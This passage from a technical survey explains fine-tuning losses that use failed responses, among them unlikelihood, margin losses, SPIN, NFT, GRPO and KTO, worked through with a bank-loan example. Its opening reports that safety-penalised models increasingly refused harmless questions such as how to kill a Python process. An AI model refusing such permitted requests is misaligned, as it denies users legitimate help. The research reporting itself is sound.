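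The test measures only whether a response is harmful, however, so a useless reply to a toxic prompt counts as a success. As the models became safer, they also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. This training included no refusals to toxic prompts for the penalised models, yet at the same level of safety they refused about as often as the models trained on safe replies. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues added machine-written answers to harmless questions of this kind and increased the weight of the penalty, and the model began to answer in languages other than English.

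### Avoiding an answer without a good alternative

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) checked what a model outputs once it stops giving the penalised answer. The study used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a good answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated the original answer, such as Madrid, in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had known it.

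Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of ordinary and negated questions, and compared several losses. Unlikelihood training penalised the original answer ("Madrid"). SFT trained the model to imitate an alternative answer of the right kind, taken from another question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer that alternative to the original. Their own loss, ALiT, exaggerates the shift that the word "not" already causes in the model's logits until a different answer scores highest. It then trains the model to match the result. Every method included a term to preserve the answers to ordinary questions.

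The first two columns come from the study, and the third is their product. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer, averaged over groups of similar questions.

| Training | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Changed and of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 58.0% | 90.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 53.9% | 75.2% |
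| SFT | 96.8% | 100% | 96.8% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 100% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 73.6% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Unlikelihood training almost always replaced the original answer, but nearly half of the new answers were not the type of thing the question asked for, such as a city. When only suitable answers were counted, the model did slightly worse than before training. On five other benchmarks it scored 52%, compared with 45% before training and 86% with SFT. Scores on general tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores and whether "Madrid" had disappeared would have missed the problem.

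Unlike in the experiments of Li and Adolphs, the unlikelihood training here included no good answers to negated questions, so this tests the penalty on its own. But the SFT model learned to give the same few answers to almost everything, and when its usual answer was the one to avoid, it changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before training. DPO was trained with good answers as well as bad ones and still produced the fewest suitable answers, so including a good response in the loss is evidently not enough if the loss only compares it with the bad one.

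## How can a loss compare two responses to the same prompt?

A loss that compares a good response with a bad one depends only on the gap between their likelihoods, not on how likely either is. Yoon and colleagues' DPO model could therefore learn to avoid "Madrid" without learning to name another city. The usual remedy is to add an SFT term, which directly raises the likelihood of the good response.

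### The margin loss

Write $y^+$ for a satisfactory response and $y^-$ for an unsatisfactory one to the same prompt. The plain margin loss with an SFT term is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\bigr) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term falls to zero and has no gradient once $y^+$ is $e^\delta$ times as likely as $y^-$. The second term is ordinary SFT with weight $\lambda$, and it continues to raise the probability of $y^+$.

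With a margin of 1, the comparison term for reply A (probability 0.2) and the flat promise C (probability 0.6) starts at $1 - \log 0.2 + \log 0.6 = 2.10$. It reaches zero when A is about 2.7 times as likely as C.

The other common version replaces each log-likelihood in the comparison with its change since the start of training, measured against the reference model:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; \delta - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Bigr)$$

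Both changes are zero at first, so every pair starts with a loss of $\delta$, here 1. The loss reaches zero when the ratio of A to C has grown 2.7-fold. For this pair, the ratio rises from 1/3 to 0.91 before training stops, which leaves A still less likely than C. The referenced loss equals a plain loss whose margin varies by pair. For A and C, that margin is $1 + \log(0.2/0.6) = -0.10$.

If each reply is again a single token with its own logit, and the developer trains on this one pair without the SFT term, the two versions stop here:

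| | A | B | C | D | Promises (C and D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 70% |
| Plain loss reaches zero | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 32% |
| Referenced loss reaches zero | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 52% |

Each step raises A's logit and lowers C's by the same amount, without changing the other two logits. This improves on the unlikelihood loss, which raised the logit of the soft promise D, but only the SFT term lowers D's logit.

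### Why length matters

Log-likelihood falls with length, so long responses score lower than short ones of the same quality. Suppose the satisfactory reply has 30 tokens and the promise has 10, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. The log-likelihoods are −3.16 and −1.05, so a plain loss with margin 1 starts at 3.11 even though both replies are equally natural. If the lengths were swapped, the loss would be zero from the start, and training on the pair would not change the model.

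Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes this bias. The margin must also shrink, because a margin of 1 per token would require the average token of the good reply to be 2.7 times as likely as that of the bad one. Normalisation also has a drawback. If training raises the probability of each token in the good reply to 0.95, that reply has a higher average log-likelihood than the promise, but its total probability is 0.21, compared with 0.35 for the promise, so the model would still write the promise more often.

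A reference model instead cancels the difference in log-probability that length causes before training, but changes during training still add up over the tokens. Sarangi and Sinha, whose losses use plain sums over tokens, set margins of 27.8 and 278.1 in an experiment with full chat responses.

### Ranking losses

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) brought the margin loss to language-model fine-tuning. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied it to human comparisons of summaries. The method clearly improved on SFT and was competitive with reinforcement learning from a reward model, while being simpler and needing less compute. It also worked with human comparisons of another model's outputs. The margin can be constant or, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes, can depend on how far apart the two responses are in score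 or rank.

The SFT term in SLiC can have a target other than the satisfactory response. In the form given by Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, the target is a sample from the model before the contrastive stage, so the term keeps the model close to its starting point rather than teaching it the satisfactory response.

RRHF, short for "rank responses to align human feedback", compares any number of responses at once. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, score each response by its average log-likelihood per token, $p_i$, and sum over all pairs in which response $j$ has a higher reward than response $i$:

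$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

They add an SFT loss on the response with the highest reward, weighted equally with the ranking loss. Giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times as much weight produced worse results in early tests. They don't use a margin, because they got good results without one and tuning it takes time. In the loan example, C adds 1.10 to the loss for being more likely than A and 1.79 for being more likely than B. D adds nothing, since it is less likely than A and exactly as likely as B, so the ranking loss does not penalize the soft promise.

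Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model gave the original model's answers an average of −1.18. Reinforcement learning raised this to −1.03 and the best version of RRHF to −0.96. Human judges found little difference between reinforcement learning and another version of RRHF, which won 27% of comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. The best of four samples from the original model scored −0.97, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns to imitate the best of its samples. They say the ranking loss is necessary, but SFT on the best sample alone has the same target, so the match with best-of-four doesn't itself show what the worse responses contributed.

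### Odds and absolute likelihoods

ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, needs neither a margin nor a reference model. It adds to the SFT loss a penalty on the ratio of the two responses' odds, where the odds of a response with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \log\Bigl(1 + \frac{\text{odds}(y^-)}{\text{odds}(y^+)}\Bigr)$$

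For real responses, $p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which normalizes for length. The odds of A are 0.25 and those of C are 1.5, so the penalty starts at $\log 7 = 1.95$. It never reaches zero, but its gradient shrinks as the odds of A rise relative to those of C. The penalty also affects the other replies. On the first step it raises D's logit by $0.11\lambda$, because lowering the odds of C partly involves raising the logits of all the other replies. The SFT term on A lowers D's logit by 0.1, so D's logit falls overall as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.9.

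Aligned supervised fine-tuning, or *ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), drops the comparison and gives each response a target of its own. Its alignment loss looks complicated in the paper, with a logistic function applied to the log-odds of each response, but it simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\bigr)$$

This loss is the SFT loss plus the unlikelihood loss, applied to whole responses. ASFT adds another SFT term. A contributes 1.61 and C contributes 0.92, independently of each other. Taken literally, the formula also has the same vanishing gradient as unlikelihood on long responses.

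Wang and colleagues defend using absolute likelihoods by arguing that comparison losses lower the bad response faster than they raise the good one. They take gradients with respect to each response's probability, and the ratio of the good response's gradient to the bad one's is $\pi(y^-)/\pi(y^+)$, so the argument holds only once the bad response is the less likely of the two. For A and C at the start, the good reply gets three times the gradient. With respect to log-likelihoods, the two gradients are always equal and opposite. The likelihood of a good response can still fall during contrastive training, but this asymmetry doesn't explain it. They report that ASFT outperformed SFT by 48% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests.

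### Discriminative fine-tuning

The losses so far compare the good response with one or a few others. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, compare it with every possible output. They treat fine-tuning like image classification, where training raises the score of the right label above the scores of all the other labels. With the log-likelihood as the score, the loss for a target $y$ is

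$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \tau \log \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

The first term is SFT, and the second depends on a temperature $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities in the sum add up to 1, so the logarithm is zero and only the SFT term remains. At lower temperatures the most likely outputs dominate the sum, so the second term penalises them most. With A as the target, the first step changes the logits as follows.

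| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT ($\tau = 1$) | +0.80 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Discriminative, $\tau = 0.5$ | +0.90 | −0.02 | −0.86 | −0.02 |

The method therefore pushes down mainly on the model's currently most likely alternative to the target. This is useful when that alternative is a mistake, as C is here. But the loss uses no labels, so it would have treated B the same way if B had been the most likely alternative.

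Guo and colleagues motivate the method with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The right and wrong answers differ only in their last token, and they point out that SFT on the right answer may leave the wrong one likely. This is true of short training runs, but SFT also lowers the wrong token's probability, and enough training would remove the mistake too.

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues estimate the sum from outputs of the original model, sometimes with a system prompt that encourages bad answers. They generate these outputs before training and keep a running average of the estimate for each prompt. Using only the latest samples worked much worse. They report that the method consistently beats SFT and, without any preference data, roughly matches SFT followed by preference training.

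### When nobody has labelled the failures

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), like discriminative fine-tuning, assumes that the model's own answers are worse than the SFT targets, but it compares them in pairs. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start from a model that has already had SFT and have it answer the prompts from its SFT dataset. The human-written answer becomes $y^+$ and the model's answer $y^-$. They then train the model with a smooth version of the referenced loss, in which the push fades gradually instead of stopping at a margin, and repeat the process with the updated model. They rejected a loss without this fading because it could keep lowering the likelihood of the model's answers indefinitely.

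Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the targets. Each answer then appears equally often as a target and as a model answer, so the updates that raise its probability cancel those that lower it. On a version of Mistral-7B that further SFT no longer improved, or even made worse, SPIN raised the average score across a set of standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2.

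The presumption that a sampled response is worse than the target is often false. Suppose A is the only target for the loan question. Of the hundred samples, 20 are copies of A, which have no net effect because the loss raises and lowers the same response. Another 70 are promises, and 10 are copies of B, a good reply that training now makes less likely. Among the samples that differ from A, one in eight is therefore a false negative. If later rounds bring the model to 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.02 for D, three in four of the samples that differ from A are false negatives. The model loses a useful way of answering, and most of the training signal teaches it to match A's wording. If the model has become better than the people or models that wrote its SFT targets, the worse response is labeled as the better one, and training makes the model worse.

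Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, try to filter out the false negatives. Their method samples at least 32 responses to each prompt and uses embeddings of whole texts to measure how similar each response is to the target. It discards the most similar responses, since they may be good, and uses up to 16 of the rest as negatives against the target. They compared it with SPIN and with DPO on labelled preference pairs, using Mistral-7B and three datasets. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of 10. The last column shows how often a reward model scored the model's answer higher than the SFT target.

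| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat | MT-Bench, Nectar | Preferred, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| SPIN, one round | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

SPIN performs almost as well as training on labelled pairs, even though it doesn't filter, so a fair number of false negatives seems tolerable when the model is much worse than its targets. The gains were mostly in conversation. All the models trained on UltraChat averaged between 58.7% and 59.7% on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

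Stricter filtering made the negatives more accurate, but beyond a point it made the trained model worse. Liu and colleagues explain that the responses least like the target are often irrelevant or too easy to tell apart from it. A similarity filter also removes near misses first, such as "The bank will review your application and approve it", which is about as similar to A as an unsatisfactory reply can be. Liu and colleagues chose to keep the least similar 25% for the two conversation datasets and 75% for HH-RLHF.

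One theoretical argument for using many negatives is that bad responses to a prompt tend to vary more than good ones, so most of the noise in the gradient comes from the negatives, and averaging over more of them reduces it. The benefit is limited, however. If the gradients from negatives have three times the standard deviation of those from positives, and are independent of them, even unlimited negatives for one target reduce the noise no more than averaging over ten ordinary pairs would.

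### When contrast beats training on successes alone

Sarangi and Sinha, who treat a whole response as a single decision, work out what the combined loss converges to with unlimited data and model capacity. If the margin is large enough, the comparison term never reaches zero for any pair, so it pushes each response by a constant amount. When every response has some chance of passing, the optimum is

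$$\pi^{\lambda}(y \mid x) = \pi^{+}(y \mid x) + \frac{\pi^{+}(y \mid x) - \pi^{-}(y \mid x)}{\lambda}$$

The first part is the success-conditioned policy. The second adds probability to responses that make up a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two replies, one of which passes 80% of the time and the other 40%, so its success rate is 60%. SFT on the successes raises the better reply's probability to 2/3 and the success rate to 67%. The better reply makes up 2/3 of the successes but only 1/4 of the failures, so the combined loss with $\lambda = 2$ and a margin of 2 raises its probability to 0.875 and the success rate to 75%. Without the combined loss, a second round of SFT on fresh successes would reach 72%.

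The gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and its guaranteed size depends on how much the chance of passing varies among the successful responses. If they all pass equally often, they occur in the same proportions among the successes and the failures. The extra push then favours none of them, so the optimum is again the success-conditioned policy. A deterministic grader is the extreme case, because every response that can pass always passes. Sarangi and Sinha therefore say that their theory doesn't explain gains from contrast in areas like math, where a program checks the answer.

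A language model used as a grader is less consistent. The theory still applies to it, but the improvement is in the chance of passing that grader. If the model grades the soft promise D inconsistently because D is hard to spot, a higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer promises.

A contrastive loss with a small margin can make a model worse. Suppose the model already gives the better of two replies a probability of 0.8, for a success rate of 72%, and the developer uses the plain loss with a margin of 0.5 and no SFT term. Because each reply sometimes passes and sometimes fails, some pairs have the better reply as the negative. Pairs that have it as the positive stop affecting training once its lead reaches the margin, but the reversed pairs keep lowering its probability. Training ends with the lead equal to the margin, which lowers the better reply's probability to 0.62 and the success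 rate to 65%.

The referenced loss can't fail in this way, because it measures the margin from the model's existing preference. Sarangi and Sinha prove that its optimum is never worse than the original model, whatever the margin and the SFT weight. That optimum can still be worse than the result of SFT on successes. In this example, the better reply passes twice as often as the other, so SFT on successes doubles its odds. With a margin below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the referenced loss stops raising the odds before they double.

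The referenced loss does at least as well as the plain one if the model already gives more probability to responses that pass more often. If the model gives more probability to the worse responses, the plain loss does at least as well as the referenced one. The pair of A and C shows the second case. The bank's model starts out giving more probability to C, the promise, and measuring from that starting point let training stop while C was still more probable than A.

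Most of these results no longer hold when success depends on a series of decisions. Sarangi and Sinha construct a problem in which both versions of the combined loss do worse than SFT on successes for every margin and every finite SFT weight. The loss scores each early choice by how often the original model succeeded after making it, but training also changes the later choices, so those success rates become out of date. The only guarantee that still holds is that training with the referenced loss never makes the model worse than the original. The single-decision theory applies to a loss on whole responses, but not to one that compares individual tokens or reasoning steps.

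### Tests of the theory

Sarangi and Sinha first tested this on an artificial problem with 32 possible actions, where they could set how well the model's initial preferences matched the rewards. With a small neural network as the policy, the referenced loss did better in 37 of 40 settings when the preferences matched the rewards, and the plain loss did better in 37 of 40 when the preferences were reversed. The other three settings were ties in each case. The referenced loss also improved on the original policy in all 675 runs. The largest margin with no SFT term always worked best, but with margins of 0.3 or less, more SFT helped.

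Their second test used the document-retrieval model, which finds passages in a collection of 8.8 million by generating short identifiers for them. They fine-tuned several versions of it, including an early and a final one, and measured the average relevance score (from 0 to 1) of identifiers sampled from the model and of its 100 top-ranked identifiers.

| Training | Sampled, early | Sampled, final | Top 100, early | Top 100, final |
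|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.394 | 0.474 |
| SFT on successes | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.386 | 0.454 |
| Plain margin loss | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.507 |
| Referenced margin loss | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.470 | 0.515 |

Contrast made the larger difference in the top-ranked results, where SFT on successes was worse than no training. As the theory predicts, the referenced loss had a larger lead over the plain one with the final version, whose preferences match the rewards better. The comparison isn't quite even, because the figures for each margin loss come from the best of 45 combinations of margin and SFT weight. Not every contrastive loss worked. DPO lowered the early version's sampled score to 0.490, and DPO with an SFT term also stayed below SFT on successes.

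### Contrast after SFT has stopped helping

A fair test of contrastive training must compare it with more SFT, since any extra training might help. Xu and colleagues made this comparison in 2023. They took answers to the same 52,000 instructions from three OpenAI models and assumed the stronger model's answer was better, which is true about 95% of the time for GPT-4 against InstructGPT. They trained LLaMA-7B in several ways. The table shows how often GPT-4, as the judge, preferred each model's answers to those of a LLaMA model given one pass of SFT on GPT-4's answers.

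| Training | Preferred, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| SLiC, GPT-4 against InstructGPT | 13.8% |
| SLiC, GPT-4 against ChatGPT | 30.4% |
| DPO, GPT-4 against InstructGPT | 45.2% |
| SFT on ChatGPT, then one pass of SFT on GPT-4 | 53.2% |
| SFT on ChatGPT, then one pass of DPO | 58.7% |
| SFT on ChatGPT, then three passes of SFT on GPT-4 | 62.1% |
| The same, then one pass of DPO | 66.5% |

Xu and colleagues considered SFT to have converged after three passes, but DPO still improved the model. On a second test, DPO raised the win rate from 48.1% to 62.5%. They didn't run a fourth pass of SFT for comparison. However, they repeated the experiment with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already learned from GPT-4's answers. More SFT didn't significantly improve its results on AlpacaEval, and the judge preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 55.8% of the time.

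SLiC did worse than SFT, even though it is a margin loss with a regularising term. Xu and colleagues suspect that its fixed margin of 1 was the problem, because the real distance between the two answers varies a lot from pair to pair. DPO instead measures that distance relative to the reference model. Length may also have mattered, because SLiC, as they describe it, doesn't normalise for it. SLiC and DPO differ in other ways too, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

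These models and their teachers are very weak by current standards. In 2026, Sarangi and Sinha ran a newer comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a two-year-old model. For each of 8,000 prompts, they collected four successful and four unsuccessful responses from the model. A reward model set each response's chance of success, and a random draw with that probability decided its label. Every method trained on the same data for up to three passes. The table gives the average chance of success on new prompts.

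| Training | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.525 |
| SFT on successes | 0.547 |
| DPO | 0.588 |
| Plain margin loss | 0.592 |
| Referenced margin loss | 0.636 |

The improvement from the best contrastive loss was five times that from SFT. The random labels guarantee the condition under which the theory predicts a gain, so the result provides little evidence of what would happen with a grader that applies a clear rule consistently. The same reward model also defined success in both training and testing, and nobody checked whether people would prefer the new responses.

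The best result also came without any SFT term. With the smaller margin, adding SFT at a weight of 1/4 lowered the referenced loss's score from 0.636 to 0.580, and heavier weights lowered it to the level of SFT alone. With a margin ten times as large, the referenced loss without SFT scored 0.509, below the untrained model, and adding SFT at the same weight raised the score to 0.581. The SFT term therefore reduced the harm from a badly chosen margin, but it also removed most of the gain from a good one.

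## How can responses be used when they are labelled but not paired?

A loss that compares two responses needs a satisfactory and an unsatisfactory response to the same prompt, but graded data often includes only one of the two. When a bank customer marks a reply as unhelpful, there is no second reply to compare it with. Even if the developer samples several replies, they may all get the same label. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that all $G$ samples agree as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a reply passes. With eight samples, that chance is 6% for the loan question, where 30% of replies pass, and 85% under the stricter specification, where 2% pass.

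Answers to the same problem also get the same label more often as training succeeds. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on counting problems, with eight answers per problem. On problems of mixed difficulty, all eight answers got the same label 26–29% of the time at the start of training and 61–70% by the end. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging how often this happens from the first step, because learning can stop while the other measurements still look fine.

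Rejection fine-tuning can use prompts whose samples all pass, but not prompts whose samples all fail. The unlikelihood loss can use both kinds of prompt, as can KTO and RIFT, which are described below. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) skips both kinds, even though it never pairs responses.

### Deriving NFT

Chen and colleagues start from the split of the old policy into a success-conditioned and a failure-conditioned part, weighted by the satisfactory rate $r$. Training should turn the model $\pi_\theta$ into the success-conditioned part, so they put $\pi_\theta$ in its place and solve for the other part:

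$$\pi_\theta^{-}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - r\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-r}$$

This "implicit negative policy" is a formula, so it needs no second network. It gives the distribution that the failures would have if $\pi_\theta$ already modelled the successes correctly. Chen and colleagues fit it to the actual failures by maximum likelihood, as in SFT. Only $\pi_\theta$ is trainable, and raising a failure's probability under $\pi_\theta^-$ lowers it under $\pi_\theta$.

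Write $R = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$ for how much more likely a response has become. Subtracting a constant from each loss, so that both start at zero, gives

$$\mathcal{L}^{+} = -\log R \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}^{-} = -\log\frac{1-rR}{1-r}$$

for satisfactory and unsatisfactory responses. For the flat promise C, with $r = 0.3$, the loss changes as follows. The last column is the strength of the downward push on C's log-likelihood, $rR/(1-rR)$. A satisfactory response always gets an upward push of 1.

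| Probability of C | $R$ | Loss | Downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |

Halving C's probability achieves more than half of the possible reduction in the NFT loss. This loss stops falling at −0.36 because the implicit negative policy then gives C a probability of 6/7, its true share of the failures. Under gradient ascent, the loss would keep falling indefinitely.

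The loss has no such limit in the other direction. In the success-conditioned policy, a reply can have at most $1/r$ times its old probability. The soft promise D starts at 0.1, so its maximum is 0.33. If an update raises D's probability to 0.33, the loss becomes infinite, and above that the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number.

### What the failures contribute

In the loan example, each of the 30 good replies gets an upward push of 1 and each of the 70 promises gets a downward push of 0.43, so both totals are 30. Because of this balance, the first NFT step has the same direction as the first rejection fine-tuning step and is 1.43 times as long, if each reply is a single token and the hundred samples match the model's probabilities exactly. Averaged over the samples, the NFT step changes the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.20, +0.10, −0.26 and −0.04, while the rejection fine-tuning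 step changes them by +0.14, +0.07, −0.18 and −0.03.

Training on failures makes a difference when samples are few. Suppose the developer draws four replies and gets one A and three copies of C. Rejection fine-tuning trains on A alone, which lowers the logit of B, another good reply, by 0.1. NFT raises A's logit by 1 and lowers C's by 1. It leaves the logits of B and D unchanged, because the drop in C's offsets the rise in A's. Training on the failures therefore keeps the model from abandoning good replies that it happened not to sample. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that the model's outputs became less varied under rejection fine-tuning and more varied under NFT.

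### The algorithm

Each round of NFT goes like this.

1. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt, grade them, and save the probability of every token.
2. Estimate $r$ for each prompt as the share of its answers that pass, $\hat r$.
3. Drop every prompt with $\hat r = 0$ or $\hat r = 1$.
4. Update the model several times on the remaining answers, using the loss below.
5. Make the updated model the new old policy and start again.

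With $g = 1$ for a satisfactory answer and $g = 0$ for an unsatisfactory one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}} = -\sum_{x,y}\omega(x)\sum_t\Bigl[g\log R_t + (1-g)\log\max\Bigl(\frac{1-\hat r R_t}{1-\hat r},\,\epsilon\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $R_t$ is the ratio for a single token. Working token by token is an approximation. Strictly, the split of the policy at a given token requires the pass rate of answers that begin with the tokens so far, and NFT uses the pass rate of the whole prompt throughout. After "Yes, your loan will be", the true rate is presumably well below 0.3.

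The loss has no gradient on prompts whose answers all fail. Prompts whose answers all pass could still be used for SFT, but the algorithm drops them too.

The clipping value $\epsilon$ limits the penalty on failures that become more likely. If D's ratio rises to 3, the fraction inside the logarithm falls to 0.14, and without clipping the penalty per unit of $R$ would be seven times its starting strength. Ordinary clipping would remove the gradient, so Chen and colleagues replace the fraction with $\epsilon$ but still let the gradient through. With their default of $\epsilon = 1$, the penalty per unit of $R$ never exceeds its starting strength. Values near zero penalize these failures much more heavily and made the trained model worse.

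The weight $\omega$ is larger for prompts that the model usually gets wrong. Chen and colleagues tried $1-r$ and $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$, which are 0.7 and 1.53 for the loan question. They found that both worked better than a constant weight, and they use $1-r$ by default.

### Results on mathematics

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 math questions with integer answers. Each of the 320 rounds used 16 answers to each of 512 questions, followed by 16 updates. The comparison included GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and DAPO, a variant that replaces prompts whose answers all get the same label. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks.

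| Training | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT matches the best reinforcement learning method here. It beats rejection fine-tuning by 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models already memorise good answers well enough and have more to gain from their mistakes. But this is weak evidence for a trend, because it comes from only two models and they differ in more than size (the 7B model was already specialised in math).

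NFT's lead may not come entirely from training on failures. Rejection fine-tuning weighted all prompts equally in this comparison, although Chen and colleagues found in their own tests that hard prompts should get more weight. The choice of prompts also seems to matter about as much as the choice of loss. DAPO, which is much the same algorithm as GRPO but replaces uninformative prompts, scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO, which trained on every prompt. NFT also replaced uninformative prompts.

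*Aletheia* (2026), which trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code, provides separate evidence that failures help. At every size, a version of GRPO that used partly outdated samples but kept the failures beat a method that used fresh samples but only the successes.

### Why NFT and GRPO coincide

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt and divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0, the result depends only on $r$:

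$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}} \qquad\qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}$$

For the loan question, these advantages are +1.53 and −0.65, and GRPO multiplies the gradient of each answer by its advantage. Before NFT's first update, when $R = 1$, NFT multiplies the gradient of a satisfactory answer by 1 and that of an unsatisfactory answer by $-r/(1-r)$. Multiplying both factors by the prompt weight $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$ gives exactly $A^{+}$ and $A^{-}$. This is how Chen and colleagues prove that the two algorithms have the same gradient on strictly on-policy data, as long as $\epsilon$ is at most 1. If the prompt weight is $1-r$, NFT instead matches Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

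A supervised loss on failures and a reinforcement learning algorithm make the same update. They take the average gradient of the successes, subtract the average gradient of the failures, and multiply the difference by a factor that depends on $r$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that for GRPO this factor is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is largest when half the answers pass and zero when all pass or all fail. Both algorithms in effect compare the successes and failures for the same prompt, so neither can use a prompt that has only successes or only failures.

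GRPO and NFT differ once the model has moved away from the policy that produced the samples. GRPO ignores a failure whose ratio has dropped below a set limit, such as 0.8, and a success whose ratio has risen above another, 1.28 in these experiments. NFT has no cut-off, so when C's probability has halved, the push on its log-likelihood is still 41% as strong as it was at the start, and successes keep their full push. If $\epsilon = 1$, both methods give the same penalty to a failure that has become more likely.

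Chaudhry's experiment made only one update per batch, so NFT with matching weights would have had essentially the same gradient there as GRPO. The experiment is therefore a second test of this kind of update against rejection fine-tuning. On 300 new counting problems, the original model scored 67.3%. Rejection fine-tuning scored 66–70%, depending on the training problems, and GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher than that. But rejection fine-tuning used samples from the original model only, whereas GRPO drew fresh samples 300 times. When rejection fine-tuning drew fresh samples three times, the largest gap shrank by 3.2 points. Learning from failures accounts for some unknown part of the remaining gap.

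*MotionEdit* (2025) uses a version of NFT for image models, which builds its implicit negative from the old and current models' predictions in a similar way.

### KTO: one label on one response

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss for data in which each prompt may have only one response, labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge risky outcomes. In that theory, people see an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and care less about each further step away from it.

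KTO measures a response by how far its log-likelihood has moved from the reference model, $s = \log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$, and compares this with a reference point $z_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(\beta(s-z_0)\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0-s)\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

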